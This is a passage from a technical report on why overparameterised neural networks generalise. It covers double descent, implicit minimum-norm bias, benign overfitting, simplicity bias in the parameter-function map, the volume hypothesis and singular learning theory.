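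Regularisation helped but was not essential. On CIFAR-10, data augmentation and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where turning the regularisers off lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisers also often failed to prevent memorisation. With weight decay and dropout on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of random labels, though the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay on.

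A companion theorem shows that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorise any outputs for n distinct inputs with d features each. Almost any choice of d weights places the inputs at distinct points along a line. A hinge, where the function can change slope, is put just before each input, and the slopes are set from left to right. The first slope sets the output at the first input, the second corrects the output at the second input without changing the first, and so on. The n hinge positions and n slopes account for the other 2n weights. Memorising the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, would need about 102,000 weights, and all the networks in the table have more than a million.

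If these networks had effectively small hypothesis classes, they could not have fitted the random labels. A small class would have kept the generalisation gap small, and no function can be expected to get more than 10% of random labels right on new images, so training accuracy would also have been about 10% at most. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a random batch of examples at each step, found the functions that fit the random labels. The effective class is therefore not small even if we count only the functions SGD can reach, rather than all those the network can represent.

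This is consistent with the classical theorems, which prove that a small class has a small gap on every distribution. They do not rule out a small gap for a large class on some distributions, but they cannot explain why these networks generalise on real images. Any explanation must distinguish between the function a network learns from real labels and the one it learns from random labels.

### A second descent

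The U-shaped curve is also incomplete. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, kept enlarging models past the point where they could *interpolate*, meaning fit every training example exactly. One experiment trained a model on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The model computed random features of each image, which are numbers calculated from the pixels by fixed random formulas, and then learned one weight per feature for each possible digit.

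As the number of features grew, the error on new digits first fell and then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. Beyond the peak the error fell again, eventually dropping below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called *double descent*, and the point where the model can first interpolate is the *interpolation threshold*. Fully trained networks with one hidden layer behaved similarly. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs, their peak came at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units.

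Wilson traces reports of the effect to at least 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons it received little attention. The peak is narrow, so an experiment with widely spaced model sizes can miss it. Regularisation and stopping training once the error on held-out data no longer improves both flatten the peak.

Double descent is consistent with the division of error into bias and variance. Variance, which is how much the fitted function changes from one training set to another, becomes very large at the threshold where the model has just enough freedom to fit the sample, and can shrink again beyond it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent does not mean a larger model is always better.

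### The smallest weights that fit

Beyond the threshold, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data, and the training procedure has to pick one. A case with one equation and two unknowns shows how gradient descent does so. Suppose a learner predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has features (1, 2) and output 5. Any weights with

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

fit the example, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). But these three disagree about the new input (1, 0), for which they predict 5, 3 and 1.

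At each step, gradient descent adds to the weights a small multiple of the shortfall times the input. If the weights start at (0, 0), the prediction is 5 too low. With a multiple of 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2), which brings the weights to (0.5, 1) and the prediction to 2.5. The next step brings the weights to (0.75, 1.5). Every step is in the direction (1, 2) and halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (1, 2).

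The *norm* of the weights is their distance from zero, the square root of the sum of their squares. It is about 2.2 for (1, 2), compared with 3.2 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). The solution (1, 2) has the smallest norm because every other solution is the sum of (1, 2) and a vector at right angles to it, and adding that vector increases the length. However, the solution reached depends on the starting point. From (2, −1), which also predicts 0 for the training example, the same steps lead to (3, 1).

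The argument applies to any linear model with more weights than examples. Zhang and colleagues note that if SGD starts from zero, the weights are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one such sum fits the data exactly, and it has the smallest norm of all the weights that do. This is an *implicit* bias because the procedure doesn't explicitly require small weights.

It also explains the shape of the double descent curve in linear models. At the threshold, only one solution fits the data, and the learner must use it even if its weights are extreme. A larger class contains more functions that fit, so the smallest of them can be smaller. If the training example's only feature were 0.1, a learner would need a weight of 50 to output 5, and would then predict 50 for a new input with a feature of 1. Adding a second feature of 2 reduces the norm of the smallest solution to about 2.5.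 Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with a curve through ten points. With 40 random features the norm is about 695 and the curve is jagged, while with 4,000 features the norm is about 159 and the curve is much smoother.

Preferring a small norm helps only if it suits the problem. For data without noise, Belkin and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on the norms of the target function and the fitted function, so a target with a small norm is easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that the solution with the smallest norm worked well on MNIST, with a test error of 1.2% without regularisation. Filtering the images first halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. Comparing norms computed from different features is therefore not a reliable way to predict which model will generalise better. It is also unclear whether a small norm counts as simplicity.

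### What more parameters do to the bias

Every model beyond the threshold fits the training data perfectly, so any further improvement must come from the choice among functions that fit. *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019) argues from this that inductive biases still matter as machine learning scales up. In Bayesian terms, more data reduces the influence of the prior, but a larger model trained on the same data increases it, because more functions fit and the choice among them depends on the prior.

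Commenters on the post raised two objections. One was that the peak disappears when engineers stop training early, as they usually do, so performance improves smoothly with size. The author agreed but maintained that larger models still have better biases. The other was from Rohin Shah, who expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to interpolate their data. Belkin and colleagues had similarly calculated that interpolating ImageNet, with about a million examples and a thousand classes, might require a billion weights, more than many image networks of the time had. Wilson notes that large language models also often have too few parameters to interpolate their data. Double descent is weaker evidence about such models, but inductive bias still matters in them because many functions with the same imperfect fit can disagree about new inputs.

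Researchers also dispute whether the second descent is real or comes from plotting error against the wrong quantity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined the experiments that Belkin and colleagues had run on methods other than neural networks. In the decision tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of parameters by adding leaves to a single tree and then, once it could not grow further, by averaging more trees. Each change on its own gave an ordinary curve, with error falling steadily or forming a single U. The double descent appeared only when one followed the other, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

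Linear regression has a similar switch that is easy to miss. With n examples and more than n features, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step combines the features into n new ones without using the outputs, and the second fits one weight to each new feature. Adding features beyond n gives the first step a better set of features to combine, but it does not increase the number of weights fitted to the outputs.

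Curth and colleagues therefore propose counting *effective* parameters. In all the methods they study, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs. They square the weights, add the squares, average the totals over new inputs and multiply by n. A method that copies the nearest training example puts a weight of 1 on one output, so it has n effective parameters. A method that averages the k nearest puts a weight of 1/k on each of k outputs, so it has n/k. All three of their double descent curves become U-shaped when plotted against this measure.

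Both sides agree that adding raw parameters can reduce error after the threshold. The new measure makes this less paradoxical, because the larger models are effectively less flexible. But the effective count falls only because of averaging, or because the learner picks the smallest-norm solution, so it depends on the learner's bias as well as its hypothesis class. There is also no agreed way to count effective parameters. Wilson counts the directions in weight space that the data determine, and argues that this number falls after the threshold in both networks and linear models. Curth and colleagues had objected to earlier uses of that measure, arguing that it does not fall in linear regression.

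Their analysis does not cover deep networks, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes a complete theory of these networks as elusive. Recent experiments suggest that the peak comes partly from choosing a single function instead of averaging over many. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the training images given random labels. The loss of networks trained with SGD peaked near the threshold. The loss of an approximate Bayesian average over many weight settings, with an explicit prior favouring small weights, had no pronounced peak.

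The difference was larger when all the labels were random. Near the threshold, the SGD networks had an average log loss of 8.66 nats, because they assigned high probability to wrong classes. The Bayesian average had a loss of 2.30 nats, the same as giving each of the ten classes an equal chance. So even at the threshold, a learner can use a hypothesis class large enough to memorise noise without predicting badly, if it averages over the functions that fit instead of choosing one.

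### Interpolating noise without much harm

A perfect fit is more worrying when some of the labels are wrong, because the learner has then copied the errors. Bartlett and colleagues explain why such a fit also defeats a more refined version of the classical explanation, in which a network's capacity depends on the size of its weights rather than their number.

Suppose each training output is the right value plus noise with variance σ². The classical bounds assume nothing about how the inputs are distributed, so they must also hold for a test that reuses the training inputs with fresh noise. On that test, an interpolating function, which fits every training output exactly, repeats the old noise. Its expected squared error is 2σ², one σ² for the old noise and one for the new, while the best possible function has an error of σ². The bounds therefore can't guarantee an excess error below σ² for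 an interpolating function, however many examples there are. If such a function predicts well, it must be because new inputs differ from the training inputs.

Bartlett and colleagues describe such a function as the sum of a simple part that is useful for prediction and a "spiky" part that makes the function pass through the noisy training points but has little effect elsewhere. Their example is a weighted average of the training outputs, in which a training point's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it. The curve passes through every training point, but between them it can behave much like an ordinary average.

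The smallest-norm solution can split in the same way. Suppose we have 100 training examples, and each output is 5 plus noise of typical size 1. Each input has one strong feature, which always equals 1, and a million weak features, each randomly +0.001 or −0.001. If the outputs average 5, the smallest-norm solution gives the strong feature a weight of about 4.95, and the weak features make up the rest of each output.

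When the learner sees a training input again, the input's weak features match the stored pattern exactly and their products add up to 1, so the learner reproduces the noise in full. A new input's weak features match each stored pattern only by chance, so the products add up to about 0.001, positive or negative. These sums partly cancel over the 100 examples, and the stored noise changes a new prediction by about 0.01.

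This depends on having many more weak features than examples. With 200 weak features, the noise in new predictions would be about as large as the noise in the training outputs. With barely more than 100, it would be far larger, and this increase produces the peak of the double descent curve.

Bartlett and colleagues give the exact conditions under which interpolation is harmless for a broad class of linear models, even though it fits the noise. The inputs must vary a lot in only a few directions, so that the learner can estimate the weights of those directions accurately. The directions in which the inputs vary little must be very numerous and carry little total variation. Bartlett and colleagues also describe models with a fixed number of input features for which interpolation can never be harmless.

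They conjecture that deep networks split up similarly, but they have proved it only for simplified two-layer networks that behave almost like linear models. In practice, label noise does some harm. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the networks still fit them perfectly, but test error rose steadily to the 90% expected from guessing.

### Wilson's case that none of this is surprising

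Wilson argues that understanding these results does not require rethinking generalisation, "and it never did". He attributes them to a flexible hypothesis class combined with what he calls a soft inductive bias (a preference bias in this report's terms). The same effects appear in well-understood models.

His main example works like Griffiths's prior for fitting curves, which disfavours large coefficients more strongly at higher powers, but it has terms up to the 150th power. The learner minimises

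(misfit to the data) + Σ γʲ wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, for instance, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x but 1,024 on x¹⁰. This polynomial gives reasonable fits to both simple and complicated patterns, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly, like the networks that memorised random labels.

In another test, Wilson compared a quadratic with two polynomials of degree 15, one penalised and one not, on three problems of different complexity. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others on every problem and at every training set size. Wilson also repeated the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, an older Bayesian method with effectively unlimited parameters. The Gaussian process also fitted every label and still generalised reasonably well, with performance declining steadily as he altered more labels.

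The relevant theorem is older than these experiments. Give each function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

The proof divides δ among the functions in proportion to their weights. If all the weights are equal, ln(1/P(h)) is ln |H|, as in a bound for a finite class. With unequal weights, the bound depends on the weight of the function the learner returns, not on the size of the class. Wilson uses Solomonoff's weights, about 2⁻ᴷ for a function with a K-bit description.

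This version can distinguish real labels from random ones. A function that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes almost certainly has no description shorter than about 166,000 bits, and at that length the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A function learned from real labels may have a much shorter description.

For this formula to guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points from 50,000 examples, with δ = 0.05, the description can be at most about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. The small Inception network's weights, stored at 32 bits each, fill 6.6 megabytes. Even so, researchers have compressed trained networks enough to get informative guarantees from related bounds. Wilson cites a result for a network with millions of weights that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

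Wilson is right that the mathematics did not need to change. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that his bound is essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on description length, but they object that it does not complete the explanation. The bound holds for any choice of weights, but it is informative only when a function with a high weight fits the data. The theorem does not address why real images should have labels that compressible functions can match, which is a question about the world.

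The account also depends on the empirical claim that training tends to find compressible functions among those that fit the data. Wilson cites evidence for this, and evidence that larger networks are often more compressible after training than smaller ones, but he calls the reason an open question.

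## Whether the architecture or gradient descent supplies the bias

Wilson's account doesn't explain why training tends to find compressible functions. The cause could be gradient descent, which in linear models ends at the smallest weights that fit the data and may have a similar bias in deep networks. It could also be the architecture. If most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, almost any search method will find one that does. To separate these explanations, researchers have studied networks with random weights, without gradient descent.

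### Drawing the weights at random

A network's *parameter-function map* maps each setting of its weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings can produce the same function, and some functions are produced by far more settings than others.

This happens even in a single unit. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them make the unit output no for every input, and four make it output yes for every input. The other 11 settings each produce a different function, such as "x₁ or x₂". No setting produces the remaining three of the 16 possible functions.

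*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws of the weights would almost certainly never give the same function twice.

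Some functions came up repeatedly. The r-th most common had a probability of about 1/(89r), which is 1.1% for the top function and 0.11% for the tenth. If the pattern also holds for functions too rare to appear in any sample, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and measured the string's *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which is roughly the number of new patterns a compression program finds as it reads the string. Every high-probability function had low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results, though the measures disagreed on some functions.

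### Why common functions have short descriptions

The relation between probability and complexity has the approximate form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived this bound in 2018 for input-output maps in general, and had found that it also described how RNA sequences fold.

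Every prior corresponds to a code in which more probable functions have shorter descriptions. Here the prior follows from the network's design. If the design takes few bits to describe, then any function that is probable under this prior must have a short description, consisting of the design followed by the function's code.

The bound implies that a complicated function can't be common, but it still allows a simple function to be rare. It also doesn't prove that a network has any bias, since a map that gave every function the same probability would satisfy it too. The evidence that networks are strongly biased comes from experiments.

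When a is 1, the bound has the same form as Solomonoff's weights. The reasons are related, since a simple function can leave many of a network's parameters free to vary, like the unused bits in Bushnaq's short programs.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used the map to derive a guarantee for networks with two possible outputs. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If a learner picks at random among the weight settings that fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error ε on new data satisfies

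−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, if random weights fit the data with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the expected error is at most about 12%. For random labels the probability averages 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound is then about 51%, no better than guessing. Like the weighted bound that Wilson uses, this bound can be lower for real labels than for random ones.

The guarantee covers a learner that picks at random among the perfect fits, so applying it to trained networks requires assuming that SGD picks in nearly the same way. Most of the later dispute concerns that assumption.

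### Weakening the preference

A correlation between simple functions and good generalisation could have another cause, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), tried to change the bias while keeping the rest of the network the same. They varied σ, the typical size of the random initial weights. Changing σ has little effect on ReLU networks, so they replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, which squash their input to between −1 and 1. When σ is large enough, a tanh network enters a *chaotic regime*, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs.

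The network had ten layers and again took seven yes-or-no inputs. Mingard and colleagues trained it on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested it on the rest. About 18 quintillion functions fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. With σ = 1, the network generalised well when the target function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. With σ = 8, it fitted the training data equally well but made many more errors on the same targets. On very complicated targets, the network did badly at both settings.

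The network with σ = 8 is still heavily biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability P(f) of a function with complexity K falls as 2^(−aK), the two effects cancel when a = 1, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If a were only 1/2, functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as probable as functions of complexity 20. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), puts a at 1 for small initial weights and below 1 in the chaotic regime.

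In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues compared this preference with a restriction by discarding every trained network whose function was more complicated than a chosen limit. The error of the learner without a bias grew steadily as they raised the limit above the complexity of the target. The network with σ = 1 did about equally well at every limit because it rarely produced complicated functions.

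They also tried to predict what SGD would find without using any facts about SGD. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the chance that the most accurate functions at that level fit a random training set by the chance that random weights produce a function of that complexity. The predictions matched the main features of the results from 1,000 training runs, for both σ = 1 and σ = 8. This is good evidence that SGD resembles random sampling in small networks.

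Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs also generalised worse with larger initial weights and more layers. These networks are too big for the full calculation, so the evidence from images is only that the pattern is similar.

Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. Among networks that already generalise, they expect the training method to matter, and they think much of the progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from the optimiser's biases.

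### Activation functions

The tanh result suggests that not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift* (2024), tested this across many architectures. They gave each network random weights, evaluated it on a grid of points and treated the outputs as a picture. They measured the picture's complexity by how high its frequencies were, by the order of the polynomials needed to build it, and by how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

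Random ReLU networks almost always produced smooth pictures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, the pictures rapidly became more complex as depth or weight size increased. Width had no effect. Modern networks commonly use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and residual connections, which let signals skip a layer. Both reduced complexity. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, increased complexity.

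Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its pictures looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but it was practically useless, which is hard to explain if gradient descent supplies most of the bias.

The biases of random networks carried over to trained ones. In one task, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster. The ReLU network learned the version with 10, but on the other two it reached perfect training accuracy and failed on new inputs. Some networks with other units solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier that controls the complexity of the functions they compute with random weights. Faster-alternating labels needed a larger multiplier. Others failed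 at every setting, so matching the complexity of the target helps but is not enough.

In another task, the label matched both a handwritten digit and the brightness of a coloured band beside it. Networks with a low multiplier relied on the colour, the simpler cue, while networks with a moderate multiplier learned the digit better.

GPT-2, an early language model, showed similar effects with random weights, before any training. It produced fairly repetitive strings of tokens, and changing its activation functions changed how repetitive they were. Researchers chose ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation because they worked. Teney and colleagues suspect that this long search selected architectures whose biases happen to suit real data.

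### The volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed what researchers now call the *volume hypothesis* in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. The hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the space, so SGD generalises well mainly because it is likely to land there. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) observe in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that this makes similar predictions to the idea that SGD approximately samples from a Bayesian posterior, because training normally starts from uniform or Gaussian random weights.

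The simplest test uses Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues compared this and other gradient-free methods with SGD and found comparable test accuracies on small training sets.

Only small training sets were practical, because the expected number of guesses is 1/P(U), where P(U) is the probability that a single guess fits the training set. For a network with no useful bias, fitting 32 examples with two possible labels would take about four billion guesses, and fitting 600 examples with ten possible labels would take 10⁶⁰⁰. A bias that suits the data reduces these numbers, but not enough to make fitting the 600 examples feasible.

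Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison on small training sets and reached a different conclusion. Widening the networks improved the ones trained with SGD but not the random ones, so they attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made both worse in similar ways, which they attributed to the architecture. They also argued that the earlier agreement between the two methods depended on how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss.

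Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used a technique from physics that treats the weights like the positions of moving particles. They estimated how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. The logarithm of that volume is the *entropy*. On four tasks, the states with the highest entropy at low training loss generally did as well as the networks that SGD found, or better. Their advantage over SGD's networks was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

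*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) applies the same technique to *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. It reports a larger advantage for high-entropy states than in the earlier tasks. It compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass. On this account, the bias of gradient descent is harmful, at least for a time, because gradient descent reduces the loss too quickly and gets stuck in an unusual region that fits the training data but does not generalise.

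### Counting networks instead of guessing them

The tests disagreed, but they used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used many more. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko studied the range between these sizes, with 30, 300 and 600 examples.

Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1, so the volume of a region is just the number of settings in it. The base network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Nobody can count these directly, so Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy:

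1. Start with some setting of the weights and an estimate of 1 for every g(A, Q).
2. Flip a few weights, usually between three and nine, and find the new accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination of accuracies by a factor, at first about 2.718.
5. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue, until the factor is almost 1.

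The third step favours combinations that are rare according to the current estimates, and the fourth makes the walk less likely to return to where it has just been. Without these corrections, the walk would spend nearly all its time among networks that fit nothing, because the vast majority are like that. The walk can visit the combinations equally often only when the estimates are in the right proportions to one another. To save time, several walks ran in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally swapped networks. The longest run still took 645 hours.

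For networks that fit every training example, the curve of g against test accuracy has a sharp peak. Random sampling would almost always give a network near that peak, so Pakman and colleagues compared the accuracy at the peak with the accuracy gradient descent reached. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first for random sampling, then for gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes.

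| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

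For the base network on MNIST, the gap between the two methods fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. The gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 in every row, though for the deeper network on MNIST it fell to 8.3 points before rising to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

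These figures are stronger evidence that the architecture supplies the bias than the gap between random sampling and gradient descent alone suggests. A learner with no bias would score 10% on MNIST. With 600 examples, the base network scores 65 points above that under random sampling and 78.5 points above it under gradient descent, so the architecture alone accounts for about five-sixths of the improvement over guessing. With 30 examples, it accounts for less than two-fifths.

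But the accuracy gap shrinks partly because both methods approach 100%. With more data, the ratio of their errors rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST for all three networks. On MNIST, random sampling made about 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and about 2.2 times as many with 600. So it isn't clear that gradient descent's advantage would disappear with enough data.

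The experiment also shows that random batches are not the main source of the advantage. Gradient descent on the whole training set did better than SGD in most of the comparisons, including all nine on MNIST.

Pakman and colleagues doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a weight setting generalises depends on the target function as well as the network, so the network alone cannot determine whether good solutions fill most of the space. They attribute the large volume of good solutions to a bias towards simple functions, on tasks where the target is simple. They also caution that networks with two-valued weights differ from the usual kind.

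### What randomly chosen networks can guarantee

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random choice can generalise in networks with ordinary continuous weights. They imagine a learner that picks at random from all the weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data to a chosen precision. Suppose the network has width W and depth D, but a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could compute the target function closely enough. After n examples, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is, with high probability, at most of the order of

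wdWD / n

up to logarithmic factors and constants.

The proof counts the ways to place the small network inside the large one. In each layer, w units do the work of the small network. Each has about W incoming weights, which must stay close to particular values so that these units ignore the rest. That fixes about wW weights per layer, or wWD in total. The weights into the other units can take any value, because the chosen units ignore those units' outputs. The fraction of the weight space that computes the target is tiny, but it shrinks exponentially in wWD instead of in the total number of weights, which is about W²D. The factor d arises because errors can grow as they pass through the small network, so a deeper small network needs more precise weights.

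For a network 1,000 units wide and ten layers deep, W²D is ten million. If a network ten units wide and three layers deep could compute the target, wdWD would be 300,000. The learner does not need to be told that the small network exists. However, the bound grows with W, so using an oversized network is still a disadvantage.

Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with m labels altered by an adversary, and the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed fraction of the labels is altered and the depth grows with the number of examples, the bound is of the order of W times that fraction. For a wide network, it is therefore useful only when very few labels are wrong. With W = 1,000 and 1% of the labels altered, the bound is of the order of 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

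These theorems show that an architecture can supply enough bias for a learner that has no other preference. Nobody can run that learner on a large network, and the theorems don't show that gradient descent behaves like it. They also assume that a small network can compute the target.

### Whether training forgets its starting point

A random network's inductive bias can affect the trained network only if it survives training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much one property of the starting point, the scale of the initial weights, survives. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10 from 25 initial scales and compared the test accuracies.

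Every network trained using SGD with a low learning rate (small steps) fitted more than 99.5% of the training data. With batches of 128 images, test accuracy was 85.0% when the initial weights were smallest and 58.6% when they were largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. With Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, test accuracy varied by only 4.3 points.

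Changing the training settings could also make SGD's result depend less on its starting point. With a learning rate ten times higher and a penalty on large weights, the spread fell to 0.3 points. A standard, well-tuned recipe, which also used momentum and data augmentation, reduced the spread to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy.

Das and colleagues argue that how much a network forgets its initial weights depends on accumulated regularisation, not on how long training lasts. A penalty of strength λ with step size η shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, so roughly e^(−λΣη) of its initial value remains, where the sum runs over all steps. With λ = 0.01 and 100,000 steps at an average step size of 0.005, less than 1% remains. Noise from random batches also erases the starting point, by an amount that depends on the sum of η² divided by the batch size. Halving the step size therefore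 reduces this effect to a quarter per step.

This limits what the experiments on the chaotic regime can show. For their image networks, Mingard and colleagues used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and stopped as soon as the network fitted the training data. Das and colleagues found that the initial scale of the weights persists under similar conditions. Large initial weights might have much less effect under the standard training recipe, though the two studies used different kinds of network.

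Training can erase the effect of the initial scale without removing the architecture's bias. Teney and colleagues took a network that favours simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complicated one. Training did not end at a complicated solution, so the architecture affects where training goes as well as where it starts. Das and colleagues describe a trained network's bias as the architecture's prior after the training procedure has filtered it.

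### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a more general account of why some solutions take up more of the weight space than others. It describes a Bayesian learner with a prior over the weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss exceeds the minimum by w². The settings within 0.0001 of the minimum run from −0.01 to 0.01. If the loss exceeds the minimum by w⁴ instead, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general, the volume of settings within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. It is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. (This λ is unrelated to the strength of a penalty.)

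In a regular statistical model with k weights, λ is k/2, because changing the weights in any direction makes the fit worse. Neural networks are *singular*: some changes to the weights near a solution have little or no effect. For example, if the right output is always zero, a network that outputs w₁w₂x is correct whenever either weight is zero. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of the settings keep the product within 0.01 of zero, but only 0.008% lie within 0.01 of the point where both weights are zero.

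Watanabe showed that after n examples, with n large, the Bayesian learner favours regions of the weight space where

nL + λ ln n

is small, with L the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose one region has a loss that is 0.01 higher than another's but a learning coefficient that is lower by 10. The formula favours the region with the lower coefficient until there are about 9,100 examples, and after that it favours the more accurate one. When some setting of the weights is exactly right, the learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n, so a solution with a small λ needs fewer examples.

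Jesse Hoogland's introduction, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, uses the theory to argue that "overparametrized" networks are not really overparametrised, because the relevant quantity is λ, which can be far smaller than half the number of weights. Hoogland also argues against explaining generalisation only by broad basins, the flat valleys of the loss in which gradient descent supposedly settles. Two basins can look equally flat in some directions but differ in how their volume shrinks near the bottom.

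Joar Skalse disagreed in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse agreed that the parameter-function map matters, having worked with Mingard, Valle-Pérez and Louis on a 2021 study that found SGD to be close to a Bayesian sampler. One objection was that Watanabe's formulas describe the limit of unlimited data, where classical theory already explains generalisation. The puzzle is why networks generalise when they have fewer training examples than weights.

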